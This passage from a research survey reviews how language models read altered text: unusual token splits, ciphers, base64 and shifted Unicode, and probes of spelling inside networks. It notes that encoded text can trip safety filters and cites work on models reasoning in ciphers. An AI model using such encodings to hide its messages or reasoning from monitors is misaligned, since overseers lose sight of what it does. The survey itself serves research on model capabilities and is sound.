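The largest Qwen3 model's score hardly changed, while the smallest lost more than half its score. A larger model was not always better, since Qwen3-14B did better with single characters (91.5%) than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The models' written reasoning contained no mention of the strange tokens and no attempt to reassemble the problem first.

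This experiment also partly replicates one by Zheng and colleagues, who tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems and found that its score fell from 82.0% to 66.0%, close to the figures that Zhuo and colleagues obtained.

### Correcting for guessing

GSM8K answers are numbers, which are hard to guess. But 11 of the 20 tests that Zheng and colleagues used are multiple choice, and on those tests retention overstates how much a model still understands after the tokens change. A model that scores 75% on questions with four options, and then guesses blindly when the tokens change, will still score about 25%, so its retention will be 33% rather than zero.

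The remedy is to subtract the chance level $c$ from both scores:

$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{ordinary}} - c}$$

This works like the relative performance gain in Scrambled Bench, except that the floor comes from the number of options instead of from an experiment.

The correction matters most for weak results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions, OLMo-2-7B fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when it received single characters, a raw retention of 42%. Subtracting 25 points from each score leaves 7.4 of the original 52 points, which lowers retention to about 14%. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects and also has four options, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 71.7% to 64.4%, and the correction only lowers retention from 90% to 84%.

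Applying it to all the multiple-choice tests gives a less flattering picture of the results with single characters:

| Model | Average retention, multiple choice | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.2% | about 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | about 55% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.2% | about 21% |

The corrected average for Qwen leaves out Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, because Qwen showed no measurable ability on it even with its usual tokens. It scored 46.0%, while random guessing would give 50%. Its raw retention on the test was still 93%, which helped raise the published average.

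The claim that models handle unusual splits well is right for Qwen, about half right for Llama and mostly wrong for OLMo, at least on multiple-choice questions. OLMo did better when it could write its own answer. With questions split into single characters, it still solved 38.1% of the GSM8K problems, down from 73.9%, and correctly answered 35.2% of a set of trivia questions, down from 70.0%. It is very unlikely to have guessed so many, so it must have understood a good share of the questions.

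Zheng and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because models reply in normal tokens even when the request uses strange ones, so a longer reply gives the model more ordinary text to build on. In the multiple-choice tests, models had to give only the answer, without any reasoning, so they didn't have this help. If this explanation is right, the answer-only requirement made the tests miss some of OLMo's ability to read strange tokens.

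### When an unfamiliar split helps

The usual tokens make some tasks harder. The Llama-3.1 tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. People group digits from the right, as in 1,000,000, so that the groups line up with thousands and millions. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, without any training on the new grouping.

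Splitting text into single characters helped the same model with three other tasks. Its score in choosing the right description of a piece of computer code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. It also got better at counting how often a letter occurs in a word (from 66.5% to 73.5%) and at finding words whose first letters spell a given acronym (from 49.7% to 57.4%). Having each letter separate obviously helps with counting letters, but it is less clear why it helps with code, where the gain was larger.

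In all four tasks, the ordinary score understated what the model could do. But the researchers built the tasks because they expected a different split to help, and they tested only one model on them. On CUTE, an existing test of manipulating words and letters, splitting the text into single characters lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7%. None of the three models improved by more than two points on any of the 20 general tests under either kind of split. An unfamiliar split seems to help when the usual one suits the task badly, and to hurt almost everywhere else.

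### How instruction tuning changes the replies

Base models can usually recognise words split in unusual ways, but they reply to requests containing them in garbled English, apparently because they copy what look like misspellings. To find out when in training this changes, Zheng and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, two families of open models whose developers have released the model after each stage. They measured the share of words in each reply that were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Base models scored 32% at best. Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning, before any training on people's preferences between answers.

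The researchers then trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on requests and responses, varying one part of the training at a time. With ordinary instruction tuning, 79% of the words in its replies were on the list. It made little difference whether the model learned to predict only the responses or the requests as well. Whether special markers or the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" separated the two also made little difference.

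When the researchers removed the separation and ran each request and response together, the figure fell to 7%. In another test, they kept the markers but removed the original requests. They split each response in two, presenting an opening as long as the original request as the request and the rest as the reply. This gave 18%.

These results support the idea that base models copy what they interpret as misspellings. The model learns to write well after a badly written request only when training presents the reply as a separate text with its own standard of spelling. The evidence that base models already recognise the split words is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers told the models to correct any typos.

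### Other languages

Almost all of these results come from English, which supplies much of the text that developers use to build tokenizers. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages, with six tests and three instruction-tuned models. The average losses, as a share of the ordinary score, were:

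| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama lost about twice as much as it had in the English tests by Zheng and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the tests differ, but the new study shows clear differences between languages. Qwen and Gemma held up fairly well in English, French and Russian but lost more in Basque and Dutch. The models were generally more sensitive to further changes in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

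Unusual splits also make the input longer, and that alone might lower a model's scores. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test with splits that were at most 5% longer than the usual ones. Scores still fell by about three points on average over 24 languages. Hungarian scores fell by almost eight points, while English, French and Chinese scores barely changed. Longer input therefore cannot explain the whole effect, but it may explain some of it, since splits of nearly the usual length also tend to keep more of the usual tokens.

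Ghosh and Jyothi also report that scores fell more on tests with short written answers than on multiple-choice tests, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found. Guessing may explain part of this disagreement. When text was split into single characters, Llama lost 49% of its score on multilingual math problems and 41% on multilingual science questions with four options. Subtracting the score expected from guessing raises the science loss to about 63%, more than the math loss. However, Qwen3-8B with random splits still lost more on math after this correction.

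The researchers left nine other languages, including Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts their text into pieces hardly longer than single characters. Many Armenian sentences have only one valid token sequence. Qwen's scores in these languages changed relatively little under the unusual splits, mainly because there was little left to split. A small loss in such a language therefore doesn't show that the model can handle unfamiliar tokens.

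## Tests with ciphers, base64 and unusual Unicode characters

A cipher or encoding replaces every letter with something else according to a rule, whereas a scrambled word still contains its letters and a word split into unusual tokens is still spelled correctly. To read the message, a model has to know the rule or work it out, then apply it throughout.

The meaning of a test result depends on how the model decodes the message. A model decodes at once when it replies with only the decoded text, so all the work happens inside the network. With a chain of thought, it can work through the message letter by letter in writing. With tools, it can run a short program, and the result is then evidence of its programming ability but not of what it can read.

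### Shift ciphers and base64

A shift cipher, or Caesar cipher, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The best-known version, ROT13, moves letters 13 places and starts again at A after Z, so "Cat" becomes "Png". The cipher preserves word lengths and the pattern of repeated letters. There are only 25 possible shifts, so anyone can try them all.

Base64 is harder to read because it doesn't work letter by letter. A computer stores each English letter as a number in one byte, which is eight bits (ones and zeros). The numbers for "C", "a" and "t" are 67, 97 and 116. Base64 joins their 24 bits and cuts them again into four groups of six:

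$$\underbrace{01000011}_{\text{C}}\;\underbrace{01100001}_{\text{a}}\;\underbrace{01110100}_{\text{t}} \;\rightarrow\; \underbrace{010000}_{16}\;\underbrace{110110}_{54}\;\underbrace{000101}_{5}\;\underbrace{110100}_{52}$$

In base64, each group of six bits is a number from 0 to 63 and stands for one of 64 characters: the capital letters, the small letters, the digits, and the signs + and /, in that order. The numbers 16, 54, 5 and 52 give "Q2F0".

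In "Q2F0", the base64 encoding of "Cat", the two middle characters each mix bits from two letters, so no character stands for a single letter. A word's encoding also depends on where the word falls in the text. "aCat" becomes "YUNhdA==", which has no character in common with "Q2F0". (The equals signs are padding.) A model therefore can't learn one fixed code for each word.

Florian Hartmann showed in a 2024 blog post, *LLMs Understand Base64*, that chatbots could answer "What is 2 + 3?" and "What is the capital of Finland?" when the prompt contained only the base64 versions. They did not do this reliably. Sometimes they replied in base64, decoded the question without answering it, or refused. Hartmann argues that models learn the rule because the web contains plenty of base64, including tutorials that show a text next to its encoding, and because learning the rule is easier than memorising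 every example.

### Memory or calculation

Two easy questions can't show whether a model has learned the rule, because it may have seen those very strings. *Base64Bench*, a test from October 2025, contains 1,700 texts, 50 of each of 34 types. They range from common words, web addresses and error messages to long strings of random characters. Models had to encode every text and, as a separate task, decode it. They had no tools and gave only the result, without written reasoning. (GPT-5 ran on its minimal reasoning setting, because programmers can't switch its reasoning off completely.)

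The test scores each answer by its similarity to the correct text, measured by edit distance and adjusted for length. A perfect match scores 1. When the task is to encode text, the test first decodes the model's answer and gives 0 if the decoding fails. A single wrong character can therefore reduce the score to 0, so the scores slightly understate how well models encode.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 75.9% of the tasks perfectly, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7% and GPT-5 65.8%. Many of the failures were near misses. With a passing threshold of 0.95 similarity, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 91.6% of the tasks and Sonnet 4 passed 89.7%. Most models were better at decoding than encoding, and models with about 8 billion parameters could do very little of either.

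The random strings are the best evidence on memorisation. A model that has only memorised examples should handle "Hello World" but fail on a random string, because no web page contains that string. The small models followed this pattern, but the large ones did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters and perfectly encoded 42%.

This rules out memorisation of whole strings, but not of short pieces. Base64 converts each group of three characters separately, and letters and digits can form only $62^3 = 238{,}328$ such groups, so a very large model might have memorised many of them. Tokens need not line up with the groups, so the model would still have to work out where each group starts, and must therefore have learned something general about base64. But *Base64Bench* can't show whether it learned the conversion rule or a large table and a way to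 use it.

No model correctly encoded a string of 1,700 characters or more, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded any random strings of 800 characters or more. A tiny error rate per character is enough to explain most of these failures, so they don't necessarily show that the ability breaks down at some length. If errors occur independently at each character, a model that perfectly decodes 58% of 130-character strings gets about 99.6% of characters right. At that rate, it would perfectly decode only about one in 30 strings of 800 characters.

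The results are also out of date, and they leave out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which refused the task or set off Anthropic's filters too often. Judging by the other Claude models, these three might have done best on the test.

### English letters in other parts of Unicode

Base64 is at least a common format. Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, tested encodings that hardly anyone has ever used.

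Unicode is a numbered list of the characters that computers can display, including the world's alphabets, emoji and musical signs. The lowercase English letters are numbered 97 to 122. Adding the same large number to each letter's number turns an English sentence into characters from a distant part of the list. This is a shift cipher that extends beyond the alphabet, and its output looks like gibberish to a human reader.

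Erziev constructed 4,342 encodings of this kind by adding multiples of 256 to each letter's number, which leaves its last eight bits unchanged. Each model received the instruction "say abracadabra" twice in each encoding, once alone and once after the unencoded word "decipher". Erziev counted an encoding as understood if either reply contained a word within three edits of "abracadabra". A manual check found no false positives. The models probably understand more encodings than Erziev counted, because each version of the prompt got only one try.

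Erziev tested 14 models, some of them on only part of the set because of cost or usage limits. These nine did best:

| Model | Encodings tried | Understood, instruction alone | Understood, with "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 (6.9%) | 1,299 (29.9%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 (2.1%) | 449 (10.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 4,342 | 177 (4.1%) | 277 (6.4%) |
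| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 4,342 | 93 (2.1%) | 144 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,445 | 9 (0.6%) | 29 (2.0%) |
| o1-mini | 990 | 5 (0.5%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 (0.6%) | 41 (0.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 (1.0%) | 13 (0.9%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 4,342 | 3 (0.1%) | 15 (0.3%) |

Even the best model failed on most of the encodings, and several small models failed on all of them. It is still surprising that any model could read a message in hundreds of encodings that nobody designed for communication.

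Adding one English word, an elicitation method that takes unusually little effort, more than quadrupled the number of encodings Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood. A tester who tried only the bare instruction would have missed more than 1,000 of them.

The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood only about half as many encodings as its predecessor, the June version. Developers don't usually release an upgrade that has lost half of a skill they care about, so this fits the idea that nobody at Anthropic was aiming for the ability or tracking it.

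### Do different models read the same encodings?

Erziev was struck by how much the models differed in which encodings they could read, even within the Claude family. Given only the instruction, Claude 3.5 Haiku understood 90 encodings and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood 93, but they had only 30 in common. The June version of 3.5 Sonnet understood 177, including 58 that the October version also understood. Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 301 but missed 49 of the June version's 177.

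These overlaps are small, but far larger than chance would produce. The sets of 90 and 93 encodings have 30 in common, while two random sets of those sizes drawn from 4,342 would have about two. So something makes certain encodings easier for all of these models.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Erziev tried each request once, using the models' default settings, which make replies vary from one try to the next. A model would not have understood exactly the same encodings on a second run, so one run is not enough to tell how much of the disagreement comes from real differences between the models.

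The overlap looks much bigger in Erziev's second comparison, which appears to count an encoding if the model understood it either with or without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the stronger model, understood 202 of the 213 encodings that the October version of 3.5 Sonnet understood, and 302 of the June version's 331. It understood a smaller share of Haiku's, 316 of 450. In each of the three comparisons, it also understood about 1,000 encodings that the earlier model had missed. The claim that different models understand quite different encodings is therefore true mainly of the bare instruction, without the hint.

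### Byzantine musical notation

One encoding that models read well adds 118,784 to each letter's Unicode number. This turns English letters into Byzantine musical symbols, which were used to write down medieval Greek church chant. The letter "a", for example, changes from number 97 to 118,881. Probably few people have ever written English this way.

The encoding looks less strange in the form in which a computer stores it. UTF-8, the standard way of storing Unicode text, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. The first bytes of a long character say roughly which part of Unicode it belongs to, and the last byte holds the final six bits of its number, plus a marker worth 128. The final six bits of 97 are worth 33, because $97 = 64 + 33$, and the shift leaves them unchanged. The last byte is therefore $128 + 33 = 161$, which is $97 + 64$. The same holds for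 all the small letters:

| Letter | Ordinary number | Shifted number | Bytes of the shifted character |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 97 | 118,881 | 240, 157, 129, **161** |
| b | 98 | 118,882 | 240, 157, 129, **162** |
| z | 122 | 118,906 | 240, 157, 129, **186** |

The first three bytes never change, and the last is always the English letter's code plus 64. Tokenizers usually work on these bytes and rarely have a single token for such an uncommon character, so the last byte may reach the model as a separate token. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), a blog post written soon after Erziev's paper, found that this happens in o200k, a public OpenAI tokenizer, which turns the symbol for every lowercase letter except "m" into three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the third identifies the letter. To the model, the musical notation may resemble English with two meaningless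 tokens before each letter.

The blog post also compared this shift with ordinary ones. For each shift, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to decode six messages and reply with only the decoded text, without written reasoning. It could work out small shifts from the message alone, but it did worse as the shifts grew. This would be expected if the model had learned the few shifts common on web pages. Yet it decoded almost perfectly at a shift of 118,784. It failed at shifts one or two places larger, so it had evidently learned something about this particular arrangement of bytes rather than a general way of handling big shifts.

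Erziev's own data support the idea that the last byte matters. When Erziev put the letter's bits near the front of each character instead of at the end, Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood only 0.9% of the encodings.

But the bytes before the last one must matter too. All 4,342 original encodings shift the letters by a multiple of 256, so "a" always has the last byte 161, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet read fewer than a third of the encodings even with the hint. In some parts of Unicode, characters are common enough to have their own single tokens, which would hide the last byte from the model, but nobody has checked how many of the failures this explains.

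It is still unclear why models learned to read such text. The blog post suggests that the training data might often contain this pattern, but its author couldn't think how. Daniel Paleka suggests an explanation based on an old convention in which the control key lowers a letter's number by 64. A model that knows this convention might treat the first two tokens as a kind of control key. The skill might also be a by-product of something the model learned for a different task.

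GPT-4o could still decipher some text when the shift was one place too large, so it can't depend entirely on the difference of 64. Anthropic has not published its tokenizer, so outsiders can't confirm that Claude receives the last byte separately. Erziev also suspects that tokenization is partly responsible, but calls this explanation "pure speculation".

### Where cipher tests found failure

The models of 2024 and early 2025 failed on most ciphers when they were tested on a wider range than in the tests above.

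Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, encrypted 262 short texts, such as invented personal and business records, with nine ciphers each. This gave 2,358 problems. The model saw three examples of texts with their encrypted versions, had to infer the rule, and then had to decrypt a new text. One wrong character made the whole answer wrong. These are the scores of three well-known models on six of the ciphers, and on all nine together:

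| Cipher | What it does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | moves each letter 13 places | 83.2% | 59.9% | 38.2% |
| Atbash | exchanges a and z, b and y, and so on | 75.2% | 79.0% | 3.1% |
| Reverse | writes the text backwards | 63.9% | 14.9% | 25.2% |
| WordShift | moves the first three letters of a word to its end | 39.1% | 29.9% | 8.4% |
| SwapPairs | exchanges neighbouring characters | 6.9% | 32.1% | 2.3% |
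| Vigenère | uses a different shift for each letter, set by a keyword | 1.9% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| All nine ciphers | | 45.1% | 40.6% | 8.8% |

Most open models scored below 1% overall. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was an exception at 25.9%.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) reports an even sharper contrast between ciphers. The test consists of 501 texts in nine encodings. Without any examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet perfectly decoded 98% of the texts in a Caesar cipher with a shift of three, 96% in Morse code and 92% in Atbash. It scored 0 or 1% on the other six encodings. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models can read only encodings that were common in their training data.

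That conclusion is too strong, since Erziev's encodings can't all have been common. Two of the six failures are also not evidence about language models, because AES and RSA encryption are designed so that nobody can read the message without the key. But the other four failures, including the one on Vigenère, show that these models had not learned a general skill of decoding. A reader who knew only about the successes with base64 and Byzantine notation would have expected too much of them.

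### What the strict scores hide

Requiring a perfect answer is a poor way to measure reading. WordShift, for example, turns "Peter" into "erPet". This changes a word less than shuffling all its letters, which GPT-4 could largely undo in the test by Cao and colleagues. Yet GPT-4o solved only 8.4% of the WordShift problems when only perfect answers counted.

Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring. GPT-4's restored sentences contained a few errors on average, so many of them would have counted as failures in *CipherBank*. WordShift also rearranges the digits of long numbers, and a model can't restore those numbers by recognising a word.

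Maskey and colleagues also measured how similar each answer was to the original text. GPT-4o mini, a small model, got only 41% of the Caesar texts exactly right, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.86 to the originals, compared with 0.19 on AES, where models could only guess. It was evidently decoding most of the Caesar texts but making mistakes in the output. Its similarity on Vigenère was only 0.23, so the same explanation doesn't account for its failures there.

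The models may also have needed more help. When Li and colleagues told them which cipher was used, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 31.8 points, to about 58%, and o1-mini's rose by 14.5 points, to about 35%. Their main difficulty had been finding the rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 5.3 points, so it mostly had trouble applying the rule. o1 solved 79% of the problems with Atbash but only 15% of those with reversed text, which is another reason to doubt that these scores measure the best a model could do. The researchers suspect that reasoning models overthink the easy ciphers.

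Some successes overstate decoding skill, because models partly decode a text and guess the rest. Li and colleagues noticed that models often replaced a word with a synonym, which no decoding rule would produce. They then took 40 of the most predictable texts and added random errors before encrypting them. A model that applied the rule to each character would have reproduced the errors, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1% and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%.

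### Learning a new code from examples

Both benchmarks mostly used ciphers that people have written about. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented a new code for each test, so the models could not have seen it in training. They replaced a fixed share of the words (strictly, tokens) in a model's vocabulary with others, so that "school" might always become "apple". The model saw 20 examples with answers, then had to answer a new question, such as whether a product review was positive.

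Some words stayed the same, and a model might guess the answer from those alone. For comparison, the researchers made a version in which "school" became a different word each time it appeared, so there was no code to learn. If a model does better when the replacements are consistent, it must have picked up part of the code from the examples.

Llama-3.1-8B judged 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly with consistent replacements and 64.7% with random ones. With 50 examples, the figures were 82.6% and 72.5%. Across four models and four kinds of task, consistent replacements gave a better score in 13 of 16 cases, but the gain was often only a few points and never reached ten. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not gain more from consistent replacements than Llama-3.1-8B did.

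This is good evidence that a model can learn a new code from the prompt, and that these models were not very good at it. They were fairly small even for 2025, and most had no instruction tuning.

A newer model, GPT-5.1, also failed at an unfamiliar code, though the task was much harder. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which the model received text in languages such as Hindi, Turkish and French, with the letters replaced according to an unknown scheme, and had to decipher it and translate it into English. For four of the five languages, it consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. This kind of letter replacement has far more possible keys than a shift cipher, breaking it usually takes letter statistics from a large amount of text, and many people would fail at it too.

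### With a chain of thought, or with tools

Few tests have covered how current models handle ciphers. In a small test from April 2026, *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Al Sweigart, who writes programming books, sent several chatbots a message in ROT13. It asked whether they understood it and told them to call him Christopher if they did. GPT-5.2 Instant, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 3 Pro all called him Christopher.

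Sweigart concluded that even the "instant" models can understand a Caesar cipher, but they worked through it before answering. GPT-5.2 Instant spent seven seconds reasoning, and DeepSeek spent 21 seconds going letter by letter, in a chain of thought many times longer than the message. Anyone who knows the alphabet could follow the same procedure, so this ability, though useful, is much less surprising than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to decode 130 random characters of base64 without writing anything down first.

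Models also need enough tokens to write out their reasoning. Maskey and colleagues asked their models to explain their steps but limited each reply to 1,536 tokens. Many of their texts were about 300 characters long, and working through one letter by letter, as DeepSeek did, could easily exceed the limit. This may partly explain some of the zeros.

It is unclear how much a chain of thought helps models understand the Unicode encodings. In informal trials, Erziev found reasoning models "extremely good" at them, and DeepSeek-R1 solved one by considering a substitution cipher. But o1-mini, the only OpenAI reasoning model in the systematic test, understood just 1.6% of the encodings it was tested on, even with the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood far more with its reasoning switched off.

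Models that work as agents, taking many steps towards a goal, are now attempting far harder ciphers. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested whether five models could break real cipher designs, counting a design as broken if at least one of two runs produced a working attack. In the easier of its two tiers, Claude Mythos 5 broke 85.7% of the designs and the open model GLM-5.2 broke 65.3%. In the harder tier, their scores on the full versions were 8.9% and 4.4%. Models went from Vigenère to these tasks in little more than a year, but the progress was in research and programming, which can let an agent break a cipher it can't read directly.

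*CryptanalysisBench* has no results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, two of the newest models, because their safeguards blocked the tasks. Anthropic's filters paused Sweigart's chat with Claude Opus 4.6 over his harmless message, and Anthropic warns on a help page that base64 and similar text can trigger such pauses. Because of these safeguards and the absence of the three Claude models from *Base64Bench*, public tests may provide the least information about the models most likely to do well.

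### Reading a text and working in it

Most of these tests ask for little more than the decoded text. Erziev's instruction is very simple, and a model told to decipher it could succeed just by writing out the decoded words. To use an encoded text, a model has to recover the meaning and then do something with it, and Hartmann's chatbots sometimes stopped after decoding.

A newer model loses little accuracy when simple questions are spelled in unusual ways. *CyrillicQA* (Thureck and Rüdian, 2026) respelled 790 questions about common misconceptions, along with the instructions and the two possible answers. One version used phonetic symbols from dictionaries. The other wrote the sounds of English in Cyrillic letters, so that "I am your father" became "Аи эм юр фадар". GPT-5.2 answered 91.1% of the ordinary questions correctly, 90.5% of those in phonetic symbols and 82.9% of those in Cyrillic.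 Each answer took only four tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought.

After correction for guessing, GPT-5.2 kept about 98% of its ordinary performance on questions written in phonetic symbols and 80% on questions written in Cyrillic. Some of the Cyrillic loss may be unavoidable, because Cyrillic has no letters for certain English sounds, so the spelling merges them with others. Thureck and Rüdian acknowledge that GPT-5.2 may have learned the answers in training, which would raise its scores in all three spellings, including the ordinary one. But the model would still have had to read the strange spelling to recognise the question.

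*All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) found that models can accurately translate many ciphers into English but become much less accurate at math when they have to reason in those ciphers.

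## What happens inside the network when it reads altered text

A language model receives each token as an arbitrary number. The number for "cat" doesn't show that the word has three letters or that one of them is an "a". Yet models can spell words, unscramble them and read them one letter at a time. To find out how, researchers have examined the numbers that open models compute between input and output.

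The network first looks up each token in a table. Each token has its own row, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called its embedding, which training adjusts along with the model's other parameters. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-2-7B. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list, and researchers call the updated list the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

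### Spelling in the embeddings

Researchers look for information in these numbers with a probe, a small separate program that they train to predict some property, such as a token's spelling, from the numbers alone. They train it on some tokens and test it on others, and if it does well on the others, the numbers must contain information about the property.

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a probe to write out a token's letters from its embedding. After training on 32,000 tokens from GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, the probe correctly spelled 32.9% of 1,000 others. When they gave it random numbers instead of embeddings, it spelled none. Some of its success came from related words, since a probe that has seen "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When they removed similar tokens and other forms of the test words from the training set, accuracy fell to 16.5%.

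Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested only whether a probe could tell if a token contained a given letter, so guessing would score about 50. They reported an average of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. This figure is probably a mistake. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that it matches the result for the letter "z" alone, and Kaushal and Mahowald's own scores for most vowels were between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano measured 84.0% for GPT-J after making sure the probe could not benefit from longer tokens containing more letters.

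### Where the spelling comes from

Grammar is one source of a model's knowledge of spelling. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens are adverbs has also learned something about their letters. When Kaushal and Mahowald gave a probe only grammatical information about each token, it scored between 52 and 61, depending on how they obtained that information. Grammar evidently explains only a small part of the result.

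Kaushal and Mahowald also suspected that models learn spelling because the tokenizer splits the same word in different ways. GPT-J's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" with a space before it. Without the space, the word becomes "d" + "ictionary", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d" + "icion" + "ary". They estimated that a long word like "dictionary", with its related forms and misspellings, appears in over 200 different splits in a large body of text. A model could learn each split separately, but learning how tokens are spelled would cover all of them, including new ones.

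To test this idea, they trained simple word embeddings on text with some of the words randomly re-split. Re-splitting 5% of the words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but re-splitting half lowered it to 62.3. The effect is small, and these were not full language models. Still, if the idea is right, it would help explain how models read scrambled text, since ordinary text would already have taught them to connect many token sequences with one word.

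Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model on altered web text. When they replaced each word piece with the same random string every time it appeared, the text kept its grammar but lost the link between spelling and meaning. Many English words that begin with "sl", for example, have to do with sliding. The probe's score fell from 66.7% to 53.8% with this change.

In a second alteration, the researchers replaced every letter at random. The probe still scored 58.2%, although this should have left it nothing to learn. A likely explanation is that byte pair encoding merges some pairs of letters before others. Pairs merged later are more likely to be split between two tokens, so the order of the tokens reveals a little about their letters. With a simplified tokenizer, the probe scored 62.4% on random letters, but 50.1% when the researchers also swapped the tokens at random, which destroyed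 this pattern.

English spelling rules provide another clue, because one part of a word limits what can follow. When the tokenizer cut words into groups of three letters, the probe scored 80.3% on groups from inside words and 50.1% on groups from the beginning, where no earlier letters narrow the options. Sato and Sasano could not rule out a more obvious source, the word lists and spelling lessons on the web.

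It is less clear how much a model gains from this knowledge. Itzhak and Levy trained one model from embeddings that already contained the spelling of every token, and the advantage disappeared within 1,000 training steps. They concluded that models learn as much spelling as they need. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding spelling to the embeddings improved models of several sizes on standard tests, most of them not obviously related to spelling. Ordinary training may therefore teach models less spelling than they could use.

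An embedding only has to identify its token, because later layers can supply the letters from their own parameters. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that Llama 3 8B could spell 94.4% of tokens with at least five letters after seeing a few examples. A probe could predict the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but it did worse with each later letter. When they probed the hidden states during spelling, accuracy rose sharply about halfway through the layers. High accuracy in the last layers is expected, though, because those layers prepare the next token, which in this task is the next letter.

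### Joining pieces into words

To read altered text, a model has to combine pieces into words. It needs this skill for ordinary text too. For example, Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that normally have a single token and cut them into two to five pieces. Attention in these models only looks back, so the last piece is the first place where the model has the whole word. The researchers examined its hidden state with a version of the logit lens, a method that, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, shows which tokens a model is considering partway through its computation. The logit lens treats the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$ as if it came from the last layer:

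$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(\ell)})$$

Here $W$ is the table the model normally uses to score possible next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues used the embedding table as $W$ instead, because they wanted to identify the current word rather than the next one.

At layer 15 of Llama-2-7B, the best match for the last piece of a split word was the original whole word in more than 80% of cases. The whole word was the best match in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When the words had a typing error instead of just being split, the share matched at any one layer peaked at about 40%.

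This method can't find words that have no token of their own. To test those words, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state of each word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With hidden states from the best layers, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a hidden state as input. For 22.6% of the words, this failed at every layer.

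The model seems to join the pieces of a word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece draws heavily on the pieces before it, and then its attention to them falls by up to 90%. After that, feedforward networks add a representation of the whole word, apparently from something like a stored vocabulary.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found what may be a side effect of this process. They trained probes to recover the current and previous tokens from a hidden state. The probes' accuracy fell quickly over the early layers at the last token of a word split into several, and at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at most other tokens. The researchers think the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, since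 it may remain in a form the probe can't detect.

They also tried to use this effect to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. For Llama-2-7B, 44.9% of the sequences they found in Wikipedia articles were multi-token names or words, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8B. The method also missed nearly all such names and words in the articles. The effect may well be a sign that the model is joining pieces, but it doesn't reliably show which ones.

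### Testing whether the model uses the rebuilt word

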